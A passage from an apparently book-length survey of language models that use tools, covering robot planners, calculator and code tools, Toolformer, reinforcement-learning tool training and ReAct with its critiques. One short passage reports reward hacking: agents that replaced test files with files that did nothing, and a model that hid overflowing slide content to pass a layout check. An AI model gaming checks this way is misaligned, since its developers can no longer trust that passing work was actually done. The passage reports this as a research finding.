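| Handling objects and moving around | 50.0% | 50.0% | 75.0% |
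| Drawers | 83.3% | 83.3% | 100.0% |
| Handling objects, with interference | 12.5% | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| Handling objects and moving around, with interference | 0.0% | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| Drawers, with interference | 0.0% | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| All tasks | 30.8% | 48.7% | 60.4% |

The percentages are rough because there were only 120 attempts in total, or about seven for each figure in the first six rows. But SayCan almost never recovered from interference, while the version with both reports often did.

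In a test with a robot arm at a table, software, rather than people, described the scene. An object-recognition model listed the visible objects, simple rules checked whether each move had worked, and InstructGPT planned the moves. The researchers added random errors to the arm's movements so that it would sometimes miss. The system finished 20% of its stacking and sorting tasks when it received only a list of objects at the start, 45% when the list was updated after every move, and 40% when it instead received reports on whether each move had worked. With both kinds of feedback, it finished 90%. The updated lists included objects that had been hidden at the start, and the model could use the success reports to decide when to retry a move.

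The reports also let the model change its plan in ways its examples had not shown. In one case, the robot failed to lift a purple block that the researchers had made too heavy. When someone told the model why, it proposed finding a lighter block and finished the task.

The classifier's reports could also be wrong. After a false report of failure, the robot repeated a finished step, and after a false report of success, it moved on too early. Sometimes the model ignored the reports and proposed using objects that weren't there. Even with better reports, the robot could not do anything that its skills didn't cover.

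### Planners and action models in 2025 and 2026

Google's current robots still use one model to plan and another to control movement, though DeepMind's Gato, covered in a later section, had used a single network for both text and robot control. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes the two main parts of the system Google released in July. Gemini Robotics ER 2 processes video and text, converses with the user and plans the steps. Gemini Robotics 2, a vision-language-action model, turns camera images and an instruction into motor commands.

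Google DeepMind's newer robot planners no longer rely on a fixed list of skills like SayCan's. In the generation before Gemini Robotics ER 2, the planner already wrote an instruction in ordinary language for each step, and the action model did some reasoning of its own before moving (Google DeepMind, 2025). In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) explain that developers now connect action models to ER 2 as tools. The planner can call them the same way it calls Google Search.

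Free-form instructions can include steps the robot can't carry out, a problem that SayCan's scoring avoided. ER 2 has no separate table of success probabilities to rule out such steps. Google instead tests whether the planner itself can predict that a task is impossible and ask a person for help when it is unsure.

ER 2 also tracks the robot's progress on video, which serves the same purpose as the reports in Inner Monologue. In one test, it sorted video frames into five bands of task completion, from 0–20% to 80–100%, and chose the right band 57.4% of the time. It was better at finding the moment of a key event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of just under a second. Hansen and Xu write that this tracking lets a robot retry a failed step without restarting the task.

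Google released the action model Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November 2026. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bins and sorted them into the order the line needed. ER tracked the overall job, and Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96% of the time, but Google did not disclose the number of attempts or the robot's speed.

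Success on other tasks varied widely. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), another Chinese report, the new model closed the lid of a toolbox in 93% of attempts, up from none with the earlier model. It moved a hanging mug to a table in 75%, up from 29%, and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%, up from none. A planner that notices failures can partly make up for an unreliable skill by retrying. If each attempt at sweeping had an independent 52% chance of success, a planner allowed three attempts would succeed about 89% of the time, but only if it could reliably tell whether the floor was clean.

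## Calling calculators, code and other programs: TALM, MRKL and PAL

In 2021 and 2022, researchers tried several ways of having language models pass exact work, such as arithmetic, to other programs. A calculator is far more reliable than a robot, which may drop a sponge even when its plan is right. If a system with a calculator gets a sum wrong, the language model has probably set up the wrong calculation or misused the result.

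### Why fluent models get sums wrong

With a few examples in its prompt, GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers perfectly. Its accuracy fell to 80.4% with three digits, 25.5% with four and 9.3% with five, according to figures quoted in *MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022). There are about eight billion pairs of five-digit numbers, so a model's training text can contain only a small fraction of these sums, and the model needs a general procedure for the rest.

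Writing from left to right makes that procedure harder to learn. People add from the right and carry as they go, but a language model has to write the leftmost digits first. Changing the last digit of the question can change every digit of the answer. For example, 4,567 + 5,432 is 9,999, but 4,567 + 5,433 is 10,000. A wrong number also looks as natural as the right one.

Researchers still disagree about why transformers struggle to learn multiplication. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) attributes the difficulty to the usual training method, next-token prediction, which doesn't push the network to connect digits that are far apart. A model trained to carry out the intermediate steps internally did learn these connections. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) instead attributes the difficulty to the problem's layout,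 and reports that 321 parameters are enough to multiply numbers of any length in a suitable layout. Both explanations imply that a network could learn exact multiplication, although a calculator can already do it.

### Calculator marks in GSM8K

The GSM8K benchmark of math word problems comes from OpenAI. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, collected 8,500 problems that take two to eight steps each, along with written solutions. Their models often made calculation errors, so they added calculator marks to the solutions used for fine-tuning. In one problem, Beth bakes eight dozen cookies, and part of the solution reads:

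`12*8 = <<12*8=96>>96 cookies`

The part in double angle brackets is a tool call. After fine-tuning, the model wrote these calls itself. When it reached the equals sign inside the brackets, the outer program ran the calculation in Python and inserted the result in place of the model's own prediction. The model then continued writing from that result. If Python couldn't evaluate the calculation, the model predicted the number as usual.

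The model could call the calculator wherever a solution needed it, whereas SimpleTOD queried its database at a fixed point. Simple rules and a fine-tuned model had added the calculator marks to the training solutions, so nobody had to demonstrate the calls by hand.

Even with the calculator, a fine-tuned GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters solved only 20.6% of the problems. When the researchers trained it to give the answer without any steps, it solved 5.2%. They gained more by training a second model, called a verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct, and using it to choose from 100 attempts. With the verifier, the 6-billion-parameter model did slightly better than a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that had a single attempt. With more than about 400 attempts, the results got worse, probably because the verifier rated some wrong solutions highly.

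### MRKL and its router

MRKL, pronounced "miracle", stands for Modular Reasoning, Knowledge and Language. Karpas and colleagues, at the Israeli company AI21 Labs, proposed it in May 2022 to combine a language model with specialist modules, such as a calculator, a currency converter or a company's customer database. A smaller neural network, the router, sends each request to the most suitable module, whereas LaMDA sent every query to all its tools. If no module fits, the request goes to the general language model. Developers can add a module by retraining only the router.

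A calculator can't take "I lost one ball" as input, so the router also has to extract the numbers and the operation from the user's words. Karpas and colleagues tested this step with a 7-billion-parameter model, leaving its weights unchanged and training only ten vectors placed in front of its input. A calculator did the arithmetic, so every error came from extracting the wrong numbers or operations.

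| Training questions | Test questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Additions of one-digit numbers | Additions of nine-digit numbers | 100% |
| Numbers written as words | Numbers written as digits | 98.7% |
| Numbers written as digits | Numbers written as words | 15.6% |
| One operation | The sum of one number and the product of two others | 1% |

The first result is far above GPT-3's 9.3% on five-digit sums, but the task was much easier. The model only had to copy two numbers and recognise the word "plus", which is no harder with nine digits than with one. The last two rows are more informative because the test questions required a different reading of the words. For example, "the sum of 2 and the product of 4 and 8" is 34, but if the model extracts (2 + 4) × 8, the calculator will return 48.

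Training on more varied questions helped. The researchers randomly split 29 kinds of two-step calculation into training and test sets ten times. The model averaged more than 90% on 22 of the 29 kinds when they were in the test set.

Putting ten examples in the prompt, without any training, was less reliable. When the numbers were written as words, this method got every two-digit addition right but no nine-digit ones, while the trained version got 98% of the nine-digit ones right. Karpas and colleagues concluded that each tool needs its own careful training and testing. Their tests used questions generated from templates, which are far more uniform than what users type, and did not measure how well the router chose between modules.

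### TALM and its growing training set

TALM (Tool Augmented Language Models) appeared the same month. It fine-tuned Google's T5 models, with 220 million to 3 billion parameters, to write a tool's input followed by a marker requesting the result. The program running the model then called the tool and added its output to the text, and the model wrote the answer.

Demonstrations of tool use are scarce, but there are many questions with known answers. TALM used these questions to create more demonstrations:

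1. The developers fine-tune the model on a small set of examples, each with a question, a tool call, its result and the answer.
2. The model attempts a larger set of questions that have known answers. It makes up to 600 attempts per question, with random sampling to vary the tool calls.
3. A program compares each final answer with the known one and adds the successful attempts to the training set.
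4. The developers fine-tune the model on the enlarged set and repeat the process.

The TALM paper describes this as a simple case of reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failed one.

For Natural Questions, TALM started with 150 demonstrations and went through two rounds. The smallest TALM, which could search for passages, beat a model with 3 billion parameters and no search. However, it searched only passages that the benchmark had already paired with its questions, which is much easier than searching the whole of Wikipedia as RAG did. On MathQA, a set of math word problems, TALM used a tool to evaluate formulas and clearly beat a model without tools. It started with about 2,000 demonstrations and improved over three rounds, with the largest gain in the first.

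Checking only the final answer lets some bad examples through. If the right calculation is 2 × 2, an attempt that uses 2 + 2 will also pass. The known answers can be wrong too. In MathQA, only about 70% of the formulas written by crowdworkers produced the listed answer. In the rest, either the formula or the answer was wrong.

### PAL and the program as reasoning

*PAL* (Program-aided Language Models; Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) required no additional training. It showed Codex a few word problems, each solved by a short Python program. Codex then wrote a similar program for each new problem, and a Python interpreter ran it to get the answer.

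In one problem, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each. The question is how much money is left.

| Line of the program | Value when Python runs it |
|---|---|
| `money_initial = 23` | 23 |
| `bagels = 5` | 5 |
| `bagel_cost = 3` | 3 |
| `money_spent = bagels * bagel_cost` | 15 |
| `money_left = money_initial - money_spent` | 8 |
| `answer = money_left` | 8 |

The model wrote only the left column. It had to work out that the cost of the bagels should be subtracted from the $23, but it didn't have to calculate the results, 15 and 8.

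About half the numbers in GSM8K are between 0 and 8, so its arithmetic is fairly easy. Gao and colleagues therefore made a harder version, GSM-Hard, by replacing one number in each question with a random number of up to seven digits. All the scores below are for Codex.

| Method | GSM8K | GSM-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 19.7% | 5.0% |
| Chain of thought | 65.6% | 23.1% |
| PAL | 72.0% | 61.2% |

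To see why chain of thought did so badly with large numbers, the researchers compared 25 of its solutions to the large-number questions with its solutions to the original ones. In 16 cases the steps were nearly identical, so the arithmetic was probably the main problem.

The exact scores on GSM-Hard are less certain, because PAL's own programs produced most of the answer key. For 71% of the questions, the researchers took the program that had solved the original problem and put in the new number. Most of the other answers came from programs from further attempts, and the researchers worked out the last 50 by hand. They checked 25 programs and found no mistakes, but if a program had solved the original by luck, its error would also be in the answer key. This gives PAL some advantage, though hardly enough to explain the 38-point gap.

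PAL depended on both running the code and giving variables meaningful names. When Codex had to predict the program's output itself, its GSM8K score fell to 23.2%. This was harder than ordinary chain of thought because the programs contained no intermediate results. Replacing names such as `bagel_cost` with single letters lowered the score from 71.8% to 59.0%. Python runs both versions identically, but meaningful names help the model connect each number to what it stands for.

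PAL also needed a model that could write code well. An early instruction-following model, text-davinci-001, scored 8.6% with PAL and 26.5% with chain of thought. Its successor, text-davinci-002, did better with PAL, scoring 65.8% compared with 46.9% with chain of thought.

Programs can help with more than arithmetic. When Gao and colleagues asked ChatGPT to count the letters in "intriguing" step by step, it split the word into "in", "tri", "gue" and "ing", and correctly added 2 + 3 + 3 + 3 to get 11. A short program that counted the letters directly gave the right answer, 10.

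### What each design needs

| Design | What people have to supply | How the model learns to use the tool |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K calculator | Thousands of written solutions, with marks added automatically | Fine-tuning |
| MRKL | The modules, and training questions for each one | Training the router |
| TALM | 150 to about 2,000 demonstrations, and many questions with known answers | Repeated fine-tuning on its own successes |
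| PAL | A handful of examples and a strong code-writing model | From the prompt alone |

PAL was the quickest to set up, and Python can replace many separate tools, but a small model may not write good enough code. TALM's method suits small models if there are plenty of questions whose answers a program can check. MRKL lets a company test and replace each module separately, which is useful for private data, but the router needs more training for every new module.

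### Right answers to the wrong question

These tools cannot detect when a model has misunderstood a problem. In one GSM8K question, Bob spends $27,000 on books for three schools, at $500 per 100 books. Each school gets $9,000 worth of books at $5 each, so the answer is 1,800 books per school. Cobbe and colleagues show a model dividing 27,000 by 500 to get 54, then dividing by three to get 18. Both divisions are correct, but the results count bundles of 100 books rather than single books.

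A model can also call the calculator without giving it anything to calculate. In another problem, Jeff and Brad share $100, and Jeff gets four times as much as Brad. The 175-billion-parameter model correctly reached 5x = 100, where x is Brad's share. It then sent the calculator just "25", got 25 back, and concluded that Jeff gets $100 instead of $80. On Bob's problem, the same model received 54 from the calculator but wrote "5400" in its solution.

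Running a program catches some mistakes, such as a misspelled variable, because Python returns an error, but it doesn't catch a valid program that does the wrong calculation. Some of the altered questions in GSM-Hard don't make sense. One describes a bumper car rink with 75 cars, of which 9,318,738 are red, and asks how many are yellow. Codex, using chain of thought, answered −55,828,829. A calculator would have corrected this to −46,593,607, which is also an impossible number of cars.

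Real requests may also lack a necessary fact or need a tool that isn't available. *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (2025) tests models in both situations and points out that many systems are designed as if neither will happen.

### Toolformer and the next few words

In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) created training examples without needing questions paired with known answers. They gave the 6.7-billion-parameter model GPT-J a few examples of each tool in use and had it insert possible calls into ordinary web text. The tools were a calculator, a calendar, a translator, a Wikipedia search and a question-answering system. They ran every call and kept those whose results made the following text easier to predict.

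For a call inserted just before token xᵢ, they measured the loss

L(z) = −Σⱼ wⱼ × log p(xⱼ | z, x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁)

The sum covers the next five tokens, with weights wⱼ that fall from 1/3 for the first to 1/15 for the fifth. The symbol z stands for any extra text placed before the passage. L⁺ is the loss when z contains the call and its result. L⁻ is the loss with no call or with the call but no result, whichever is lower, so a call gets no credit for hints in its own wording. The researchers kept the call if

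L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold chosen for each tool. Suppose a result raises the probability of the next token from 1% to 90% and changes nothing else. The loss then falls by 1/3 × log 90, or about 1.5.

One web page stated that Venus was 1.47 times hotter than expected and gave the two temperatures, 735 and 499. Dividing them gave 1.47, and this call scored 1.59. Another page mentioned "85 patients (23%)". Dividing 85 by 23 gave 3.70, which did not help predict the next words, and the call scored −0.02. The rule was imperfect, since a search for "fast train success" scored 0.92 despite returning an irrelevant passage about a song.

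After fine-tuning on the text with the remaining calls, Toolformer solved 40.4% of the problems in ASDiv, a set of simple math word problems. It solved 14.8% with its tools disabled, and GPT-3 solved 14.0%. Toolformer and GPT-3 had no worked examples in their prompts, so their scores aren't comparable with PAL's 79.6% on ASDiv. To encourage calls, the outer program also started one whenever the call marker was among the model's ten most likely next tokens.

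The method needed more than a million documents to produce only a few thousand useful calculator calls. Schick and colleagues generated each call separately, so Toolformer never learned to use one tool's result as the input to another. They also allowed only one call per answer, whereas ReAct, covered next, mixes tool calls with free-form reasoning over many steps.

### Learning tool calls by trial and error in 2025 and 2026

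Many current systems force tool calls into a valid format by restricting which tokens the model can write, as GopherCite did for quotations. This prevents malformed calls, but a valid call can still have the wrong content. To teach models when a call is useful, developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning. Like TALM, these systems learn from whether an attempt succeeded, but they can also use failed attempts, which TALM discarded, to make the choices in them less likely.

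*ToRL* (Li, Zou and Liu, 2025) started with a 7-billion-parameter base model pre-trained for mathematics and gave it no demonstrations of tool use. The model could write Python while solving a problem, and the outer program returned the result or an error message. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. Over the first 100 training steps, the share of solutions containing code rose from 40% to 80%. The finished model solved 43.3% of the problems from AIME 2024, a difficult US school competition, about 14 percentage points more than a model trained with reinforcement learning but no tool.

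Li and colleagues also tried deducting half a point for code that failed to run. This didn't improve the results, perhaps because the model could avoid the penalty by writing code too simple to solve the problem.

*ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead began by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on demonstrations, which were written solutions with calculations automatically replaced by code and its output. The model then scored 40.9% on the same competition. Reinforcement learning with the code interpreter raised this to 67.0%, while a version trained to reason only in text reached 40.0%. The model's solutions also became about 40% shorter, because code replaced long written calculations.

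Developers have since extended this training from calculators to whole working environments. *Kimi K2* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot, describes generating demonstrations with real and simulated tools, then using reinforcement learning in real and simulated environments. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes training the next model to coordinate several agents working in parallel, because one long chain of calls is slow. Lambert reports that Moonshot created more than 51 million isolated test environments for Kimi K3, released in July 2026. Some contained imitation versions of Gmail and Slack, and a single attempt could involve thousands of tool calls.

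The gains can be large. Lambert reports that NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 55.7% on the telecom tasks of tau-bench, the customer-service benchmark, after fine-tuning on demonstrations. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 82.7%, and a final stage, in which it learned from several specialised models, raised it to 92.9%.

A system trained this way can also learn to satisfy the check without doing the task. Lambert describes agents that replaced the files used to test their work with files that did nothing. GLM-5 was rewarded for slides that fitted the page, and learned to hide the content that overflowed. Its developers fixed this by changing the program that displayed the slides.

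## Alternating reasoning and action: ReAct

Toolformer could call a tool only once per answer, so it could not use one result to decide what to look up next. Chain-of-thought prompting lets a model reason at length but without checking anything. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) combined reasoning with tool use. The model wrote a short thought, issued a command, received the result and wrote another thought. Shunyu Yao, who had built CALM, did this work as an intern at Google, mainly with the 540-billion-parameter PaLM.

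### Thoughts as actions

At step t, an agent has the context

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

and its policy picks an action from the action space A. In a simulated kitchen, A would include commands such as "open fridge 1". ReAct enlarges this to

Â = A ∪ L

where L is the set of all possible texts in ordinary language. An action âₜ chosen from L is a thought. It does nothing to the environment and produces no observation. Its only effect is to make the context longer:

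cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ)

The model's next choice then depends on the thought as well as on everything before it. After the thought "I have the knife, and next I need to go to the sink", the command "go to sink" is a likely continuation.

Because L is unlimited, an agent that started from random weights would be unlikely to find useful thoughts by trial and error. Yao and colleagues instead relied on what PaLM had learned in pre-training, and did not change its weights in the main experiments. The prompt contained one to six worked examples, in which a person had solved a similar task and written out thoughts along with the commands.

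For factual questions, the examples had a thought before every command. Household and shopping tasks involve many routine commands, so those examples had thoughts only at important points, and the model chose when to write one.

### One question in five steps

For factual questions, the model had three commands:

- `search[entity]` returns the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, or five similar titles if there is no such page.
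- `lookup[string]` returns the next sentence on the page that contains the string, like the "find" function in a browser.
- `finish[answer]` gives the answer and ends the attempt.

This was a much weaker search tool than RAG's retriever. Yao and colleagues chose it so that the model would have to reason about what to look for.

One of the worked examples is a question about the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny extends into. The table paraphrases the thoughts and observations.

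| Step | Thought | Command | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need to find the area, then its elevation range. | `search[Colorado orogeny]` | It was an episode of mountain building in and around Colorado. |
| 2 | This doesn't mention the eastern sector. | `lookup[eastern sector]` | The eastern sector extends into the High Plains. |
| 3 | I need the elevation of the High Plains. | `search[High Plains]` | The name refers to two different regions. |
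| 4 | I need the one in the United States. | `search[High Plains (United States)]` | The land rises from around 1,800 to 7,000 feet. |
| 5 | That is the answer. | `finish[1,800 to 7,000 ft]` | The attempt ends. |

RAG would have searched once, using the original question, which doesn't mention the High Plains. Here the third command uses words from the second result, and the fourth thought corrects a search that was too vague.

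### Fewer invented facts, more faulty reasoning

Yao and colleagues tested ReAct on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, and on FEVER, where the model must decide whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't settle it. They made the prompts for the simpler methods by deleting the thoughts, the commands or both from the ReAct examples.

| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER |
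|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 28.7% | 57.1% |
| Chain of thought | 29.4% | 56.3% |
| Chain of thought, most common of 21 answers | 33.4% | 60.4% |
| Commands without thoughts | 25.7% | 58.9% |
| ReAct | 27.4% | 60.9% |
| ReAct, then the 21-answer vote if it runs out of steps | 35.1% | 62.0% |
| The 21-answer vote, then ReAct if no answer wins half | 34.2% | 64.6% |
| Best systems trained for the task | 67.5% | 89.5% |

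On HotpotQA, ReAct did worse than simply asking for the answer, but the differences between the single-attempt methods are small. In a separate test on 500 random questions, ReAct with PaLM scored 29.4%, two points above its score in the table. The best combination beat the vote alone by only 1.7 points on HotpotQA, and every prompted method was far behind the trained systems.

ReAct and chain of thought differed more in the kinds of mistakes they made than in their scores. The researchers sampled 50 right and 50 wrong answers from each and sorted the wrong ones by cause.

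| Cause of the wrong answer | ReAct | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts or reasoning | 0% | 56% |
| Faulty reasoning, including repeated steps | 47% | 16% |
| Search returned nothing useful | 23% | Not applicable |
| Answer right, but worded differently from the label | 29% | 28% |

ReAct sometimes got stuck repeating the same thoughts and commands. It could also choose a poor plan. When a question listed nine cast members of *Hairspray* and asked about a tenth, the model began searching for the nine one by one. In a FEVER example, it had to judge the claim that Soyuz was part of the American space program. The claim is false, but neither page the model found confirmed or refuted it, so the model answered that there was not enough information.

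Despite the zero in the first row, 6% of ReAct's right answers rested on made-up facts or reasoning, compared with 14% of chain of thought's. One question asked which of two board games came out first, *San Marco* or *About Time*. The search found a district of Venice for the first name and no page for the second. The model then wrote that *About Time* is a 2013 film and that *San Marco* therefore came first, which happened to match the label.

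### A simulated household

ALFWorld is a text game in which an agent carries out chores such as cleaning a knife and putting it on a counter. There are six types of chore, and a home can have more than 50 places to look. For each type, Yao and colleagues wrote out three solved games with thoughts. Each prompt contained two of the three, and using every pair in both orders gave six prompts per type. They tested these prompts on 134 games in unseen settings.

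| Method | Average of six prompts | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 57% | 71% |
| Commands without thoughts | Not reported | 45% |
| ReAct with restricted thoughts | 48% | 53% |
| BUTLER, trained by imitation | Not reported | 37% |

The paper's main figure, 71%, comes from the best of six prompts, which the researchers chose by its score on the test games. A user with one prompt should expect closer to 57%. BUTLER's figure is also a maximum, taken from eight runs. Even ReAct's worst prompt scored 48%, ahead of the best result without thoughts. GPT-3 reached 78.4% with the prompts that had worked best for PaLM, so the result did not depend on one model.

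In one game, PaLM without thoughts picked up a knife and tried to clean it in the sink while standing at a counter. The game's response was that nothing had happened, and the model repeated the same sequence of commands until the attempt ended. With thoughts, the model wrote that it had the knife and needed to go to the sink next, and it finished the chore. But thoughts did not improve the best score on chores involving two objects, which was 41% either way.

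The third row of the table compares ReAct with an imitation of Inner Monologue, the robot planner that received reports on each step. The imitation's thoughts could only restate the goal and the current part of it. In the knife game, the model wrote that it needed "a clean knife", picked up a dirty one, and put it on the counter without cleaning it. The comparison shows that planning the next step in words helped, but it isn't a fair test of Inner Monologue itself, which got its reports from cameras and people.

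### Shopping with a list of requirements

Yao had also helped create WebShop, a simulated online store with 1.18 million real products. An agent gets a request, such as a nightstand with drawers and a nickel finish for less than $140, and has to search, choose the options and press "buy". It succeeds only if the product it buys meets every requirement.

| Method | Share of requirements met | Success rate |
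|---|---|---|
| ReAct, one worked example | 66.6% | 40.0% |
| Commands without thoughts, one example | 62.3% | 30.1% |
| Imitation of 1,012 human attempts | 59.9% | 29.1% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 62.4% | 28.7% |
| Human experts | 82.1% | 59.6% |

Asked for a sixteen-pack of apple cinnamon banana chips under $50, the version without thoughts bought an $85 box from the top of the results. ReAct first wrote down why each of the top three products fell short, then opened the most promising one and found it came in the right flavour and pack size. Human experts looked at far more products and reworded their searches more often, but Yao and colleagues considered this still too difficult for prompted models.

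### The GPT-2 that ReAct left out

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Butlers*, Micheli and Fleuret (2021) had fine-tuned a GPT-2 with 345 million parameters on 3,553 demonstrations. It solved 95% of the same 134 ALFWorld games, more than BUTLER did.

They trained their GPT-2 by behaviour cloning. It wrote each command itself, given the goal and as much of the game's history as fit in its context window, whereas CALM's GPT-2 proposed commands for a second network to choose from. CALM's model had failed in ALFWorld because it could not produce valid commands there.

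Micheli and Fleuret also trained a copy on only 42 demonstrations. They then let it practise and fine-tuned it on its own successful attempts, much as TALM did later. To test whether the models had only learned the game's phrasing, they used goals people had written, such as "warm up apple to put in fridge" instead of "put a hot apple in fridge".

| GPT-2 fine-tuned on | Unseen games | The same, with goals worded by people |
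|---|---|---|
| 3,553 demonstrations | 95% | 57% |
| 42 demonstrations | 40% | 22% |
| 42 demonstrations, then its own successes | 60% | 37% |

Yao and colleagues acknowledge this much better result in a footnote but leave it out of their comparison because the model had been trained on all six types of chore together. That is a weak reason, because GPT-2 had to work out which type of chore it faced, whereas ReAct's prompt always contained two examples of the right type. *Plan, Eliminate, and Track* (2023), a later paper on ALFWorld, did include GPT-2 as a baseline. Its system did worse than GPT-2 on the standard goals but better on goals written by people.

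Even with the omission, ReAct's main advantage was that it needed very little human input. Eighteen solved games were enough to write all the prompts, and the average prompt did about as well as the GPT-2 model trained with 42 demonstrations and practice. But ReAct used PaLM, which had more than 1,500 times as many parameters as GPT-2. For someone with thousands of demonstrations and one fixed task, the small fine-tuned model was better and far cheaper to run.

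### Training smaller models to use the format

ReAct's results also favoured fine-tuning for smaller models. The PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters did worse on HotpotQA when prompted with ReAct than with any of the three simpler methods, because they had trouble learning to reason and act from a few examples. Yao and colleagues then fine-tuned these models on 3,000 ReAct attempts that had ended in correct answers, and did the same for the other methods.

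Fine-tuning reversed the order, making ReAct the best of the four methods at both sizes. The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter ReAct model beat every prompted 62-billion-parameter model, and the 62-billion-parameter version beat every prompted 540-billion-parameter model. Yao and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on answers alone, or on chains of thought, mostly makes a model memorise facts, some of them false, while fine-tuning on ReAct's attempts teaches it how to look facts up, which carries over to new questions.

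FireAct, a follow-up that Yao describes in his thesis, used a stronger model such as GPT-4 to produce the attempts. The researchers converted the successful ones to ReAct's format and fine-tuned a smaller model on them, which could then work without examples in its prompt. *Better than Your Teacher* (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in ALFWorld, with GPT-4o as its teacher. GPT-4o with a ReAct prompt solved 65.7% of unseen games, and the trained Llama model solved more.

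### Did the thoughts matter?

The sharpest criticism of ReAct came from Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) at Arizona State University. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* kept the ALFWorld games and changed only the worked examples, to test whether success depended on where the thoughts appeared, what they contained, or how closely the examples matched the task. The figures below come from a 2025 journal version, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati), which added more models and WebShop.

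| Worked examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands without thoughts | 34.3% | 44.0% | 70.0% | 43.3% |
| ReAct | 27.6% | 50.7% | 26.7% | 56.6% |
| All the thoughts at the start | 46.6% | 61.9% | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| Thoughts with no useful content | 30.0% | 41.0% | 36.6% | 30.0% |
| Objects and places renamed with synonyms | 1.6% | 47.6% | 10.0% | 50.0% |
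| Both examples from another type of chore | 1.6% | 5.2% | 3.3% | 6.6% |

In the last row, where the examples showed a different chore, every model failed almost completely. The chores share most of their commands, so a model that understood the household should have been able to learn from these examples. GPT-3.5 Instruct also dropped from 52% to 9% when the examples showed how to put away one object and the task was to put away two. Verma and colleagues conclude that the models were largely imitating examples that closely resembled the task, not reasoning. A person therefore has to supply suitable examples for each kind of task.

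The evidence about the thoughts themselves is more mixed. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better without thoughts than with ReAct, and three of the four models did better when all the thoughts came at the start. But replacing the thoughts with empty advice, such as to take a deep breath, cut Claude's success rate from 56.6% to 30%, so the content apparently mattered for that model. GPT-4 and Claude played only 60 games per prompt, so differences of a few points between their scores mean little.

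Yao and colleagues used the same solved games as examples for ReAct and for acting without thoughts, so the examples' similarity to the task can't explain ReAct's original advantage. Prompts with all the thoughts at the start were also sensitive to the choice of examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score with them fell from 46.6% to 10.4% when both examples came from another type of chore. Few-shot prompting seems to have been fragile in general, and ReAct did not fix this.

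Two further results in the journal version are weak evidence against ReAct. GPT-4o scored zero in ALFWorld with every prompt because it added explanations to its commands, which the game could not parse. Bhambri and colleagues did not adjust the program that read its output, so that all models faced the same conditions. *Better than Your Teacher* added a general instruction and got 65.7% with the same model. In WebShop, no model passed more than 8% of the tasks, with or without thoughts, so differences between methods would be hard to detect. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that their randomly chosen requests may have resembled the worked example less than the original requests did. But the original test used a single example for 500 requests, so it can't have matched many of them closely.

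The ReAct team appears not to have published a reply, but their paper contains one small piece of evidence that thoughts could steer the model. In a failed ALFWorld game, a person deleted a false sentence from one thought and added hints to another, and the model then changed its behaviour and completed the chore. This was a single hand-picked example, and the hints supplied new information, so it doesn't show how often the model's own thoughts changed the outcome.

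### The demonstrations of autumn 2022

Around the same time, developers began showing agents on real websites. On September 14, 2022, the start-up Adept announced ACT-1, a model for operating software. Adept's *ACT-1* (2022) defines general intelligence as the ability to do whatever a person can do at a computer. According to 4o4-ai's summary of the announcement, ACT-1 worked through a Chrome extension. It received a simplified version of the page and could click, type and scroll. In one video, a user asks for a house in Houston for a family of four with a budget of $600,000, and ACT-1 adjusts the filters on the property website Redfin until a match appears (Spiria's *ACT-1, your new AI assistant* (2022)). Other videos show it using Salesforce, Google Sheets and Craigslist.

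Two weeks later, Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, published the code for *natbot*, which let GPT-3 control a browser. Willison (2022), in *30th September 2022*, called it an "extremely devious hack". The program turned the structure of the page into text and gave it to GPT-3, which responded with the next command. Friedman's suggested improvements included a better prompt, a better way to represent pages, and a recorder for collecting human feedback.

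In October, Harrison Chase released the first version of LangChain, an open-source library for connecting language models to other programs. It later included a ready-made ReAct agent, so developers didn't have to write the loop themselves. The agent worked from a description of the tools, without solved examples.

These projects made the idea of a web agent easy to grasp, but their demonstrations included no success rate on a fixed set of tasks, no count of failed attempts and no comparison with people. Adept's videos were also sped up, which hid how long each task took. An agent that succeeds 40% of the time, as ReAct did in WebShop, needs only two or three attempts on average to produce a video of a successful run, but it is too unreliable to buy things unsupervised.

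ReAct's experiments used restricted environments, which made them safer and their results easier to measure. The model could read Wikipedia but not edit it, and its purchases in WebShop were not real. Yao and colleagues warned that an agent with wider access might look up private information or take harmful actions.

### What reasoning models kept

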